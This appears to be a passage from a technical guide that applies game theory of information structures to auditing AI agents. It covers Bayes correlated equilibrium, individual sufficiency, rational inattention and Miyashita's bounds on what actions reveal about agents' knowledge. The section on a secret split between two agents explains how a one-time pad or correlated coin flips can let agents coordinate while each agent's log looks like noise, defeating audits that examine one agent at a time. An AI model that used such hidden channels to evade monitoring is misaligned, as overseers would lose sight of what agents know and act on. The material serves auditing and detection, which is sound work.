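So far, the agents' information has been given. In models of *rational inattention*, which Christopher Sims introduced in 2003, agents choose how much to learn and incur a cost for learning. In *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention*, Denti and Ravid (2023) ask which outcomes are possible when an agent that learns nothing incurs no cost, learning more always costs more, and an agent can choose a less informative version of any signal available to it.

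Under these assumptions, an outcome must be obedient and satisfy a condition called *separation*. Separation requires that if an agent holds different beliefs about the state and the other agents when it takes two different actions, no single action can be best under both beliefs. Otherwise, the agent could take that action in both cases and avoid the cost of telling them apart.

Suppose each of two agents can fund project A, fund project B or hold cash. One project is better, but neither agent knows which. If both fund the same project, each earns 2 if it is the better one and 1 if it isn't. Otherwise both earn nothing. In the record, both fund A on some days and hold cash on the others. This play is obedient, because funding A is an agent's best choice when its partner funds A, and an agent whose partner holds cash earns nothing whatever it does. But an agent would earn just as much by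 funding A every day, so it would do that if it had to pay to find out which kind of day it was. Free information can explain this record, but information bought under Denti and Ravid's assumptions can't.

The example depends on an exact tie between the payoffs from holding cash and from a failed attempt to fund a project. If holding cash earned slightly less, no agent would ever do it, and the record would fail the ordinary obedience test. Denti and Ravid prove that for almost all payoffs, every obedient outcome has outcomes arbitrarily close to it that also satisfy separation.

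The investment game shows how little difference the extra condition usually makes. When both agents invest in exactly two thirds of the bad states, they would do equally well by never investing, so the shared report is worth nothing to either of them and neither would pay for it. But if they invest in 60 percent of the bad states, the report is worth 0.03 a day to each, and the auditor can't tell from their play whether they got it for free or paid any price up to that amount.

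Denti and Ravid warn that their result about almost all payoffs doesn't cover many important applications, including auctions and competition between a few large firms. Payoffs in these settings have a special structure in which ties can be common. Auditors are likely to encounter AI agents in these same settings, so they can't assume that the source of the information makes no difference.

Many AI agents don't fit the model of paid information. When a developer puts a forecast in the prompt, the agent gets it for free and can't choose a less informative version. The separation condition then has no justification, and the auditor should test only obedience. The model fits better when an agent pays for searches or has a limited number of tool calls, but only if the agent's objective includes those costs. Even then, a data vendor may sell only complete reports, so the agent could learn more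 than it needs for its decision. Free inputs can also take effort to use, but whether an agent economises on that effort as the theory assumes is an empirical question.

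## When are two information structures impossible to tell apart?

The agent that chose contracts left the same record whether its source was all-or-nothing or noisy, but adding a fee of 0.6 per contract made the records differ. The two sources are therefore observationally equivalent in the original game but distinguishable in the game with the fee. An auditor who can set up new games will want to know whether any game could distinguish two information structures, because if none can, further tests of behaviour won't help.

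Telling two information structures apart requires comparing the whole set of outcomes each one allows, because agents with the same information can play in different ways. Knowing that a lone agent gets a report that is right 60 percent of the time ruled out nothing in the investment game, but it rules out some outcomes in the contract problem with no fee. There, an agent with the report must choose correctly at least 60 percent of the time, because it could follow the report, while an agent without it need only be right half the time.

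### Ordering information structures by what they rule out

Bergemann and Morris introduced a way to rank information structures for several agents in their 2016 paper on Bayes correlated equilibrium. Let tᵢ be agent i's signal under a structure S and t′ᵢ its signal under another structure S′. Imagine that each agent gets both signals. Many combined structures of this kind exist, because the two sets of signals can be correlated with each other in many ways. S is *individually sufficient* for S′ if, in at least one of them,

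Pr(t′ᵢ | tᵢ, t₋ᵢ, θ) = Pr(t′ᵢ | tᵢ) for every agent i.

In other words, once agent i has seen tᵢ, it learns nothing more from the signal t′ᵢ about the state or about the other agents' signals in S.

If S consists of the signals in S′ plus some extra documents, it is individually sufficient for S′, because an agent that has seen everything learns nothing from seeing part of it again. Many pairs of structures cannot be ranked. In the market with demand forecasts, for example, neither separate forecasts nor a shared forecast of the same accuracy is individually sufficient for the other. If the separate forecasts were individually sufficient, the shared one would be a noisy version of each agent's own. Adding noise would make it less accurate, so it would have to be an exact copy of every agent's forecast, which is impossible when those forecasts differ. The same argument works in the other direction.

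Let S and S′ be two descriptions of the signals that the auditor knows the agents have. The agents may also have any further information. By the theorem, S is individually sufficient for S′ if and only if, in every basic game, every BCE outcome under S is also a BCE outcome under S′. More informative known signals shrink the set of BCE outcomes because they give each agent more opportunities to deviate.

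Individual sufficiency shrinks the set because every BCE outcome under S is also a BCE outcome under S′. In a BCE under S, the imagined mediator recommends actions based on the state and the S signals, and no agent that knows tᵢ and its own recommendation would gain by disobeying. Suppose the S′ signals are then drawn from the combined structure without affecting the recommendations. Since t′ᵢ adds nothing to tᵢ about the state or the others' S signals, it also adds nothing about the others' recommendations. An agent that sees tᵢ, t′ᵢ and its recommendation therefore still can't gain by disobeying. An agent that sees only t′ᵢ and its recommendation can't gain either, because it has less information for deciding when to disobey.

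For the converse, we need a game that exposes any failure of individual sufficiency. Each agent reports its S signal and earns a payment based on how well the beliefs implied by that report predict the state and the others' reports. With a suitable payment formula, honest reports earn the most. Each agent can also make small side bets on every combination of state and others' reports, at the odds its reported signal implies. With the S signals, it is an equilibrium for everyone to report honestly and decline the bets. If S′ allows this outcome too, the reports and the S′ signals form a combined structure in which no agent wants to bet. So learning t′ᵢ doesn't change the odds agent i assigns after seeing tᵢ, which is the condition for individual sufficiency.

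With one agent, there are no other agents' signals to learn about, so the condition is that t′ is a noisy version of t, which is Blackwell's condition. In Blackwell's result, an agent with a better signal can achieve more outcomes, yet in this theorem it has fewer BCE outcomes. The results are compatible because Blackwell counts every outcome the agent could produce using only its signal, even if it chooses badly. A BCE allows the agent to know more than its signal but requires it to choose the best action given what it knows.

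When several agents interact, better information has two effects at once. It lets agents tie their actions more closely to the state and to one another, but it also gives them new reasons to deviate. This is why, as Bergemann and Morris explain in their 2019 survey, economists have long observed that the rule that a better signal is worth at least as much as a worse one has no general counterpart in games. BCE sets aside the first effect, because it already allows the agents any extra information they might need.

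### Beliefs about beliefs

When two structures are individually sufficient for each other, what remains the same depends on the agents' *belief hierarchies*. An agent's first-order belief is its probability distribution over the states. Its second-order belief is its joint distribution over the state and the other agents' first-order beliefs, its third-order belief covers their second-order beliefs, and so on without end.

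In the market, the agent with a forecast of 112 estimated demand at 106. If the others have separate forecasts, it expects their estimates to average 103, halfway between 100 and 106, and it expects them to put the average estimate at 101.5. If the forecast is shared, all of these numbers are 106. An auditor who asked each agent only for its estimate of demand would miss the difference between the two structures, which appears from the second level on.

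According to Bergemann and Morris, two structures are individually sufficient for each other if and only if they produce the same beliefs and higher-order beliefs about the state. They can then differ only in redundancies, Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir's 1985 term for cases where several signals give an agent the same belief hierarchy. One structure is individually sufficient for another only if we can turn the second into the first by giving the agents more information and removing redundancies.

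A redundant signal can still reveal information when combined with another signal. But if an agent tosses a coin before reading its forecast, and the coin has no connection with anything else, an observer loses nothing by ignoring it.

### A secret split between two agents

*Robust Predictions with Bounded Information* (Brooks, Du and Haberman, 2024) gives an example in which the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each of two agents privately sees a fair coin flip, and the flips match exactly when the state is 0. After seeing its own flip, each agent still considers both states equally likely, knows that the other agent does too, knows that the other agent knows this, and so on. Their belief hierarchies are therefore the same as those of agents with no information, even though the two flips together reveal the state.

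The agents can use the flips without comparing them. Suppose each chooses A or B, and each earns 1 if their actions match in state 0 or differ in state 1, and 0 otherwise. With no information, every combination of actions earns each agent an average of 1/2. But if each agent plays A after heads and B after tails, both always earn 1. Neither could do better, so this is an equilibrium.

The set of BCE outcomes is nevertheless the same in every game whether the auditor knows about the flips or knows of no signals. Take any BCE outcome when the auditor knows of no signals, and draw the flips from their distribution in each state, independently of the recommended actions. Each agent's flip is then equally likely to be heads or tails whatever the state and the recommendations, so it gives the agent no reason to disobey. Knowing about the flips therefore doesn't let the auditor rule out any outcome.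 Perfect coordination was already a BCE outcome because the auditor had allowed for any further information, including the flips.

The definition of individual sufficiency gives the same answer. A single flip reveals nothing about the state, and the no-information structure contains no other signals for it to reveal, so the no-information structure is individually sufficient for the flips. It would not be sufficient if the definition also required t′ᵢ to be uninformative about the others' signals in S′, because a flip does reveal how the other agent's flip relates to the state.

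The example also shows that individual sufficiency differs from a comparison of what the agents know jointly. The two flips together reveal the state, yet the structure with no information is individually sufficient for the flips. Conversely, the flips are not individually sufficient for a structure in which agent 1 alone learns the state, even though the two flips together also reveal it.

### Auditing agents one at a time

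When both agents play their flips, the record looks like this:

| | State 0 | State 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both play A | 1/4 | 0 |
| Both play B | 1/4 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays A, agent 2 plays B | 0 | 1/4 |
| Agent 1 plays B, agent 2 plays A | 0 | 1/4 |

An auditor who compares agent 1's actions with the state will find no connection, since agent 1 plays A half the time in either state. The same is true of agent 2. Comparing the two agents' actions without the state also shows no connection, because they match exactly half the time. There is a perfect pattern, but the auditor can see it only by looking at both actions and the state together.

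Reading the agents' inputs separately doesn't help either, because each log contains a random bit. The same is true of longer messages encrypted with a one-time pad, a cipher that combines a message with a random key of the same length. If one agent holds the encrypted report and the other holds the key, each file looks like noise, so a developer with logs from only one agent can't recover the report.

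If the auditor paid each agent separately to guess the state, each would be right half the time. The auditor would be correct to conclude that neither agent knows the state, but wrong to conclude that the pair can't act on it. One short message from agent 1 saying what it saw would also tell agent 2 the state, whereas a message between two agents with no information would change nothing.

Even the full record establishes only the minimum information the agents must have. If both agents knew the state and also shared a random number, they could produce the same table, with one playing the random number and the other adjusting to it. They would get a payoff of 1 under either explanation, so obedience can't rule out either. The individual tests are useful again here, because agents that know the state could guess it correctly when rewarded for doing so.

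### What counts as equivalent when agents have nothing else

The auditor can use BCE to work out what agents might do if they have *at least* certain signals. An experimenter who has built the whole information structure knows that the agents have *exactly* those signals, so the right comparison is between sets of Bayes Nash equilibrium outcomes. Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya (2013), in *Garbling of signals and outcome equivalence*, characterise when two structures produce the same outcomes under this and two other equilibrium concepts. For Bayes Nash equilibrium, the structures must be *individual garblings* of each other, which means that the agents could turn either structure into the other if each independently added noise to its own signal.

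Brooks and colleagues give a simple test, which merges all of an agent's signals that lead to the same beliefs about the state and the others' signals. Two structures are equivalent in every game exactly when their merged versions are the same apart from labels, and one round of merging is enough. Merging removes a coin toss unrelated to anything else but preserves the split secret, because heads and tails lead to different beliefs about the other agent's flip and the state together. Equivalent structures differ in nothing that could affect a choice in any game of this kind, so an auditor doesn't need to tell them apart.

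Between Bayes Nash equilibrium and BCE lie several concepts that let an outside device coordinate the agents to a limited extent. The matching game shows where the split secret stops making a difference:

| Equilibrium concept | What the agents may have besides their signals | Best average payoff, no information | Best average payoff, split secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes Nash equilibrium | Nothing | 1/2 | 1 |
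| Agent normal-form correlated equilibrium | Coordinated random plans drawn without regard to the signals or the state | 1/2 | 1 |
| Belief-invariant Bayesian solution | Messages that depend on everyone's signals but tell no agent anything new about the others' signals or the state | 1/2 | 1 |
| Belief-invariant BCE | The same kind of messages, which may also depend on the state | 1 | 1 |
| BCE | Any information | 1 | 1 |

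*Garbling of signals and outcome equivalence* covers the older concepts in the first three rows. In these, the device has at most the agents' information, so it can't give agents with no information the secret they lack. If the device can respond directly to the state, it can generate the two flips itself, and the structures become equivalent.

The choice between these criteria depends on whether the auditor can rule out unlogged inputs. If a developer has isolated two agents and logged everything they received, perfect coordination in the matching game proves that they had some information. If the agents could have had other inputs, the same play is consistent with the logs, and the auditor has to look for a source outside the logs.

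A one-way comparison is more complicated than equivalence. Olivier Gossner showed in 2000 that one structure allows every Bayes Nash outcome of another, in every game, only if the agents can imitate the other structure and have no reason to stop imitating it. Agents with the split secret can imitate agents with no information, because if one ignores its flip, the other gains nothing by using its own. But suppose agent 1 tries to imitate an agent with a blurred flip by treating a quarter of its heads as tails. It would still know which of its tails were really heads, and this would help it predict how agent 2's flip relates to the state, so it would have a reason to use its original flip. By Brooks and colleagues' version of the theorem, there are games in which agents with the blurred flips can reach an equilibrium outcome that agents with the exact flips can't.

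This problem does not affect the best achievable payoff when all agents have the same payoffs. Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya (2010) study this case in *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests*, and rank structures by the highest payoff each one makes possible under a given equilibrium concept. In Bayes Nash equilibrium, agents with exact signals can do at least as well as agents with blurred ones. They could imitate the blurring, so their best plan is at least as good. That plan is also an equilibrium, because an agent that gained by deviating would make everyone better off, which is impossible if the plan is already the best.

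*Comparison of Oracles* (Lagziel, Lehrer and Wang, 2025) ranks sources that make public announcements to agents who already have private signals. One source dominates another if it can match the other's equilibrium outcomes in every game. In the split-secret example, publicly announcing agent 1's flip would tell an outsider nothing about the state, but it would reveal the state to agent 2, who has a private signal to combine with it. An auditor who judged such a public data feed by its content alone would wrongly conclude that it was worthless.

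### When two structures are almost equivalent

An auditor's description of what agents know is never exact, and small errors in it can matter a great deal. *Incomplete Information Robustness* (Morris and Ui, 2025) starts from the matching game with no information and adds a third state with small probability ε. In this state, agent 1 does best to play A, and agent 2 wants to do the opposite of agent 1.

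The state depends on a hidden counter. Zero gives the rare state, odd numbers give the state in which the agents should match, and other even numbers give the state in which they should differ. Low numbers are slightly more likely than high ones. Agent 1 learns only which of the sets {0}, {1, 2}, {3, 4}, and so on contains the counter, while agent 2 learns only which of {0, 1}, {2, 3}, and so on contains it. When the counter is 2 or more, each agent considers the two ordinary states almost equally likely, much as it did with no information.

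At 0, agent 1 plays A. When agent 2 learns "0 or 1", it considers 0 slightly more likely and plays B. When agent 1 learns "1 or 2", it considers 1 slightly more likely, expects B from agent 2 and plays B to match it. The reasoning continues through all the numbers and leaves a single equilibrium, in which both agents earn 1 every time. As ε shrinks, their play approaches the pattern of the split secret, with their positions on the counter taking the place of the coins.

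An auditor who assumed that the agents had no information at all would predict an average payoff of 1/2, and would be wrong however small ε was. Belief-invariant BCE avoids this error because it includes the coordinated outcome. Morris and Ui prove that this outcome is robust, meaning that every sufficiently similar game has a belief-invariant BCE close to this outcome. No Bayes Nash equilibrium of the original game is robust.

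Bergemann, Morris and Veiel (2024), in *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures*, work out how similar two structures must be for their outcomes to be similar in general. They use the idea of *common p-belief*. An event is common p-belief if every agent gives it probability at least p, every agent gives probability at least p to everyone doing so, and so on. Two structures are within ε of each other if, under each of them, with probability at least 1 − ε, the agents have common (1 − ε)-belief that their belief hierarchies are within ε of hierarchies that can occur under both structures.

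Their main result is that when structures converge in this sense, their belief-invariant BCE outcomes converge in every game, and that no weaker notion of closeness guarantees this. Convergence of outcomes here means that the outcomes of one structure are close to outcomes of the other in which agents may make small mistakes. The proof that closeness is sufficient carries play over from one structure to the other wherever there is near-common belief that the hierarchies are similar, and lets the agents adjust elsewhere. The proof that it is necessary builds a game in which agents report their beliefs and then make a second choice. Agents whose beliefs occur under only one structure have a clear best choice, and others follow because they expect those agents to make it, as in the counter example.

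How close the structures have to be depends on the game. In the proof, the permitted distance shrinks as the stakes or the number of possible combinations of actions and states grows, so a description of the agents' information that is good enough for a small test may be too crude for a large market. For a single agent, two structures are close if their distributions of beliefs about the state are close in the ordinary sense. The same is true for several agents whose beliefs are independent or perfectly correlated, because a chain of doubts about what others believe cannot arise in either case.

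An information structure is *simple* if each agent has finitely many possible belief hierarchies and no two of that agent's hierarchies share the same first-order belief. In a simple structure, an agent's probabilities for the states determine everything it believes about the others. Bergemann and colleagues prove that every structure has simple structures arbitrarily close to it. So if the auditor allows for coordinating signals like the flips and for very small mistakes by the agents, a finite record from one game can never rule out every simple structure.

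## How does reacting to other agents hide what an agent knows about the world?

Suppose each producer in the market with demand forecasts now has a private forecast, with its own error, and a public forecast that every agent sees. Both errors have a standard deviation of 10, as does demand. An agent's private forecast is 112 and the public forecast is 100. The agent gives equal weight to the two forecasts and the usual demand of 100, so it estimates demand at 104. In equilibrium, it expects the others to produce 51 units on average, so it produces 104 − 51 = 53.

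On another day the private forecast is 100 and the public one is 124. The agent estimates demand at 108. But the other agents have also seen the public forecast, so it expects them to produce 55 units on average and again produces 53 itself. Its estimates of demand and of the others' output have both risen by four units, so its own output is unchanged.

A lone agent that matched its output to expected demand would have produced 104 and then 108. Miyashita works out how much an auditor can still learn when agents react to one another.

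### The model

Miyashita's model covers this market and many others. Each agent's best action is a linear function of its estimate of the state and its estimate of a weighted average of the others' actions. The weights can differ for every pair of agents, so an agent may want to move with some rivals and against others. Each agent can have any number of signals. The state and all the signals are jointly normal, so every estimate is a linear function of the signals. Agents' errors can be correlated in many patterns. The model has so many agents that no single one affects the average, but its equilibrium is also the limit of the equilibria of finite games as the number of agents grows.

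Almost every game of this kind has exactly one equilibrium in which actions are straight-line functions of the signals, and Miyashita assumes that the agents play it. In the market, if f is the private forecast and y the public one, each agent produces

x = 12.5 + f/4 + y/8.

Because everything is normal, means, variances and covariances describe the outcome completely, and obedience reduces to two equations. When all agents have the same payoffs, these are

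E[x] = r·E[A] + s·E[θ] + k

Var(x) = r·Cov(x, A) + s·Cov(x, θ).

In the market, the variance of an agent's output is 21.9, its covariance with the average output is 15.6, and its covariance with demand is 37.5. Since r = −1 and s = 1, the second equation becomes 37.5 − 15.6 = 21.9, which is correct.

### One signal that explains the record

In Miyashita's canonical information structure, each agent gets a single signal of the form

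hθ + noise,

where h is zero or positive and the signal has a variance of 1. The noise is unrelated to the state, but different agents' noise can be correlated. Theorem 2 of the paper shows that for any equilibrium outcome, there is a canonical information structure that produces the same outcome with the same payoffs.

To see why, consider the days when an agent produced 53 units. Demand averaged 105.1 on those days, and the others' output averaged 52.1. If the agent had received only the instruction "produce 53", these would have been its estimates, and its best output would have been 105.1 − 52.1 = 53. The same is true of any other output, so the agents could have produced this record if each had known only its own output in advance. Bergemann and Morris's proof for games in general uses the same argument. We can always split an output into a part that changes linearly with θ and a remainder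 that is unrelated to θ, so rescaling the output gives a signal of the required form.

Miyashita draws two conclusions from the theorem. Anyone who only wants to explain one record can assume each agent had a single signal. But even an auditor with a perfect record and full knowledge of the payoffs can't tell whether each agent had one signal or several.

In the market, an auditor who took the canonical structure literally would slightly underestimate the agents' accuracy and greatly underestimate how much they depend on a common source. The canonical structure gives each agent one forecast, whose error has a standard deviation of 7.5 and a correlation of 0.2 with any other agent's error. Each agent actually has two forecasts. If it averages them, the error has a standard deviation of 7.1 and a correlation of 0.5 with another agent's error.

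### Recovering the signal from the record

Theorem 3 shows how to calculate the canonical structure. The auditor first compares average output at two levels of demand. In the market, an agent averages 46.25 units when demand is 90 and 53.75 when it is 110. Its average output therefore rises by β = 7.5/20 = 0.375 units for each extra unit of demand.

The auditor then looks at days with the same demand. Output still varies because the forecasts contain errors. The variance of each agent's output, γ, is 7.8, and the covariance between two agents' outputs is 1.6. Dividing 1.6 by 7.8 gives the correlation of 0.2 between the agents' noise.

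Demand has a variance of σ² = 100, so it accounts for β²σ² = 14.1 of the total variance in output. The noise accounts for the other 7.8. The canonical signal therefore removes

β²σ² / (β²σ² + γ) = 14.1/21.9 = 0.643

of the uncertainty about demand. (In Miyashita's version of this example, the printed formula for the noise squares the sum of two error terms. It should add their squares, or the two shares won't sum to 1.)

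For this calculation, the auditor needs to know how far apart the two levels of demand are, but not the levels themselves. The variance γ is the same at every level because the distributions are normal. The calculation also doesn't use r or s, so it works even if the auditor doesn't know the agents' payoffs.

The signs of the correlations are harder to determine. If two agents' outputs tend to move in opposite directions when demand is constant, their signals may have opposite errors, or the agents may react to similar signals in opposite ways. Miyashita resolves this ambiguity by defining every canonical signal so that it rises with the state, which lets the auditor tell from β which way each agent reacts. If an agent's average action doesn't change with the state, β is zero, and the auditor can recover only the strength, not the sign, of the correlation between that agent's noise and another's.

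### The least an agent must know

The variance reduction of 0.643 is a lower bound on what the agent knows about demand, because an agent's signals are at least as informative as its action, just as they were for the lone agent that chose contracts. Miyashita's Proposition 1 states the bound for normal signals:

variance reduction ≥ β²σ² / (β²σ² + γ).

The right-hand side is the squared correlation between action and state, or the R² of a regression. In the market, each agent's two forecasts together remove two thirds (0.667) of the uncertainty, so the bound is very close to the true value. With 100 days of data, the standard error of the estimate would be about 0.06, more than twice the gap between the bound and the true value.

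The record gives a similar lower bound on what an agent knows about the others. In the market, it shows that an agent could have predicted at least 51 percent of the variance in another agent's output. The agent could actually have predicted 62 percent using its two forecasts.

The bound also applies to a group of agents, but watching more agents doesn't always close the gap. If many producers pooled their private forecasts, the errors would average out and they would know demand almost exactly. But their outputs all contain the error in the public forecast, which doesn't average out, so the outputs never remove more than 90 percent of the uncertainty about demand, however many producers the auditor watches.

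A high correlation doesn't show where an agent's information came from. If an agent has no forecast but gets a message about what a well-informed rival will produce, its own output will tend to follow demand. Miyashita calls such a correlation spurious because it arises through other agents. The bound still holds, because the rival's plan is evidence about demand. But an auditor who suspects that the agent saw a confidential demand report can't confirm that suspicion from the correlation alone.

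### When the bound is exact

The bound equals what the agent knows only if the agent's action is perfectly correlated with its estimate of the state. In a 2024 draft, Miyashita gives a formula for the gap that uses the angle between the vector of the agent's responses to its signals and the vector of those signals' correlations with the state. The revealed variance reduction divided by the true one is the squared cosine of this angle, which equals the squared correlation between the agent's action and its estimate of the state. In the market, this ratio is 0.643/0.667 = 0.964.

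Proposition 2 in the 2026 version lists several cases where the bound is exact. It is exact if the agent doesn't react to the others, because its expectations about them then don't affect its action. It is also exact if the agent's signals don't change what it expects the others to do. This happens if the others' best actions don't depend on the state, if their signals contain no information about the state, or if the agent's signals are unrelated to theirs.

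The bound is also exact for an agent that has a single signal and responds to it. Both of the agent's estimates then depend only on that one number, so its action does too. If the producers had only their private forecasts, an auditor could recover the accuracy of those forecasts exactly, however strongly the producers reacted to one another.

The auditor can infer the agent's information only if the agent responds to it. Suppose all the other producers know demand and each raises its output by one unit whenever demand rises by one. A small agent supplies the difference between demand and their average output. This difference never changes, so the agent always produces the same amount, whether it has a perfect forecast or none. The auditor therefore learns nothing about the agent's information from its output.

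An LLM agent that reads several documents before placing one order is unlikely to fit the single-signal case. Miyashita's draft shows that the gap generally closes if the agent takes at least as many different actions as it has signals. For example, if a producer used the same two forecasts in two markets with different values of r, its outputs would be two different weighted sums of them, so an auditor could solve for both forecasts.

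Sometimes the auditor can observe one of the signals directly, such as the public forecast. The auditor can then estimate how output responds to it, subtract that response, and recover the private forecast from what is left. The auditor may also be able to design a test in which the agent has no reason to react to others.

### What kind of information stays hidden

An agent's information can stay hidden only if it leaves the agent's action unchanged. It must therefore change the agent's two estimates by amounts that cancel out:

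r × change in E[A] + s × change in E[θ] = 0.

In the market, the estimates must rise or fall together by the same amount, as they did between the two days on which the agent produced 53. With strategic complements and a positive s, they must move in opposite directions.

If the auditor knows r and s, this condition also limits how much an agent can know. Hidden information must be related to both demand and the others' output in the right proportion, and the auditor can see from the record how closely those two move together. In the market, the record leaves room for very little hidden information. No information structure that fits the record can remove more than 0.667 of the uncertainty, so the agents' actual forecasts are as informative as the record allows.

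An auditor who knows what kinds of signals the agents have can do better. Bergemann and Morris show that if each agent has one private and one public forecast with independent errors, and r is known, the correlations in the record determine the accuracy of both forecasts. In the market, this calculation correctly gives a standard deviation of 10 for each error. If the auditor wrongly assumed that r was zero, it would give 8.3 for the private forecast and 16.7 for the public one.

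### How large the gap can be

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, study agents that want to match their actions to the state and coordinate with one another. Their combination of a private and a public signal has become standard, and we can use it to see how the gap depends on r.

To keep the formulas short, measure the state, the forecasts and the actions as deviations from their averages. Let the state and the error in the public forecast each have a variance of 1. The private forecast has precision p, which means that its error has a variance of 1/p. The agent's best estimate of the state is then

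E[θ] = (pf + y)/(p + 2).

Suppose the others all choose af + by. Their private errors cancel out, so their average action is aθ + by. The agent's best action is therefore

r(a·E[θ] + by) + s·E[θ] = (ra + s)(pf + y)/(p + 2) + rby.

In equilibrium the agent follows the same rule as the others, so the weights on f and y in this expression must equal a and b:

a = (ra + s)p/(p + 2)

(1 − r)b = (ra + s)/(p + 2).

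Dividing one equation by the other gives a/b = p(1 − r). An agent that cared only about the state would weight the forecasts in the ratio p to 1, but in the game the ratio is p(1 − r) to 1.

Bergemann and Morris explain the difference by noting that all the agents respond to the public forecast, which makes it a better guide to their average action than an equally accurate private forecast. An agent therefore relies more on the public forecast when it wants to be near that average (strategic complements), and more on the private one when it wants to be away from it (strategic substitutes).

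Writing m for p(1 − r), the variance reduction that play reveals is

(m + 1)² / [(m + 1)² + m²/p + 1],

while the true variance reduction is (p + 1)/(p + 2). The table shows the results when the forecasts are equally accurate (p = 1) and s = 1. The agent always knows the same amount, and its true variance reduction is 0.667.

| Interaction strength r | Weight on private forecast for each 1 on public | Variance reduction revealed by play | Apparent correlation between agents' errors | Slope of action on state |
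|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 0.643 | 0.20 | 0.375 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.50 | 0.667 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.664 | 0.61 | 0.804 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.643 | 0.80 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.545 | 0.99 | 5.24 |

The bound is the same at r = −1 and r = 0.5 because in both cases the agent gives one forecast twice the weight of the other, and the two are equally accurate. When r is 0.9, the bound is still above the 0.5 that the agent would know from either forecast alone.

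The apparent correlation between the agents' errors changes much more. At r = 0.9 the agents seem to rely almost entirely on one source, although each has an equally good private forecast. An auditor could correctly conclude that the agents' *actions* share a source of error, but not that the agents have no independent information.

The gap is wider when the agent neglects its better forecast. Suppose AI analysts publish estimates of demand, and their scores depend 99 percent on closeness to the average published estimate (r = 0.99) and 1 percent on closeness to the truth (s = 0.01). Each analyst's private forecast is nine times as precise as the public one (p = 9), so an analyst scored only on closeness to the truth would give it nine times the public forecast's weight. Under this scoring rule, each analyst instead gives it less than a tenth of the public forecast's weight. The published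 estimate is 48 percent the public forecast, 48 percent the usual level of demand and only 4 percent the private forecast.

The analyst's information removes 0.91 of the variance in demand, but its published estimates reveal a reduction of only 0.54. An auditor might reasonably think the analyst had little information beyond the public forecast. Knowing the payoffs doesn't narrow the range much here, because the record fits any variance reduction from 0.54 to 0.91.

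Strategic substitutes can also hide a lot when the private forecast is less precise than the public one. Suppose it has a tenth of the public forecast's precision (p = 0.1) and r = −9, as in a market where extra output lowers the price very steeply. The agent then gives the two forecasts equal weight. It knows 0.52 but reveals only 0.27, because it avoids acting on good information that everyone else also has.

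### Reading the slope as if the agent acted alone

If s = 1, an auditor can judge a lone agent's knowledge by how strongly its action responds to the state, because the action is the agent's estimate plus a constant. If the agent's signals remove two thirds of its uncertainty, its estimate moves on average by two thirds of any change in the state. The slope β of its action on the state therefore equals the variance reduction.

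When agents react to one another, reading the slope this way can understate or overstate what an agent knows. In the last column of the table, the slope is 0.375 at r = −1, so the auditor would conclude that the agent knows little more than half of what it does. At r = 0.5 the slope is 1.2, and the auditor would notice that something was wrong, because no signal can remove 120 percent of the uncertainty. The slope of 0.804 at r = 0.2 is more dangerous because it overstates what the agent knows but looks plausible.

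Knowing r doesn't make the slope reliable. Bergemann and Morris show that fully informed agents would have a slope of s/(1 − r), and that noise in the signals makes the slope smaller. Dividing the observed slope by the fully informed one gives 0.375/0.5 = 0.75 at r = −1, which is too high, and 1.2/2 = 0.6 at r = 0.5, which is too low. The calculation corrects for how strongly the agents react overall, but not for how they divide their attention between the two forecasts.

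The scale of an agent's responses doesn't affect the bound, because the bound compares two parts of the same action. If an agent doubles all its responses, the variance due to the state and the variance due to noise both quadruple, so their ratio stays the same. The bound can understate what the agent knows, but it never overstates this if the record is accurate.

### What the bound guarantees after a tax

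Miyashita's tax authority wants to predict what will happen when it changes the tax. If producers keep a share 1 − τ of the price, each one's best output is

x = (1 − τ)(E[θ] − E[A]).

A tax of 20 percent therefore changes r from −1 to −0.8 and s from 1 to 0.8.

The authority can't assume that the agents have the canonical signals it recovered before the tax. Those signals produce the same record as the real forecasts when there is no tax, but they may not do so under a new tax. With the 20 percent tax, they imply an output variance of 16.7, while the true figure is 16.5. The difference is small here, but the authority can't rely on it being small without knowing the real forecasts.

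It can rely on the lower bound. If the agents keep the same forecasts, these still remove at least 0.643 of the uncertainty about demand, whatever the tax. Proposition 3 turns this into a guarantee about how much output will vary. When all agents have the same negative r and the same s, the average variance of their actions is at least

(s/(1 − r))² × variance reduction × σ².

This is the variance that would result if all the agents shared a single forecast. Each would then know that the others were responding to the same news, and would respond less itself. No other information of the same accuracy makes actions vary less. With the 20 percent tax, the formula gives a minimum variance of (0.8/1.8)² × 0.643 × 100 = 12.7.

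When r is between 0 and 1, the guarantee is s² × variance reduction × σ². This is the same as if the agents didn't react to one another, because wanting to move with the others can only add to the variance.

The variance matters to the authority because it affects profits and tax revenue. Since a producer's output x equals the after-tax price it expects, its expected revenue after tax is x², its cost is x²/2, and its expected profit is x²/2. Informed producers earn more because they produce more when demand is high and less when it is low. The tax raises τ/(1 − τ) times x² on average, so producers' information increases tax revenue too.

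| Amount per producer per day due to information, with a 20 percent tax | Guaranteed | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | 6.3 | 8.3 |
| Tax revenue | 3.2 | 4.1 |

The profit formula printed in Miyashita's paper leaves out the factor of one half. It gives a profit of 12.7, which is more than the producers actually earn from their information.

Average output under the tax is 44.4 units whatever the agents know, and that average alone brings in revenue of about 494 per producer. Information adds less than 1 percent to this, because demand in this market usually stays fairly close to its average. It would add more in a market where demand varied more.

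The bound also doesn't help the authority choose a tax rate. Guaranteed revenue is τ(1 − τ)/(2 − τ)² multiplied by a number that doesn't depend on the tax, so it is highest at a tax of two thirds whether the forecasts are good or bad. The authority can use the producers' past output to work out how much revenue it is guaranteed at each rate, provided that the tax doesn't lead them to buy worse forecasts.

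## What if the observer does not know the agent's goals either?

The tax authority knew r and s because it knew the demand curve and the producers' costs. An auditor of AI agents may know neither, and developers may not reveal what they told their agents to pursue. In the model with straight-line best actions, an agent's goals affect its play only through r, s and the constant k. Bergemann and Morris work out which of these numbers an observer can recover from a complete record of actions and states. Which ones are recoverable depends on how much the observer already knows about the agents' information.

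### Recovering the goals from known forecasts

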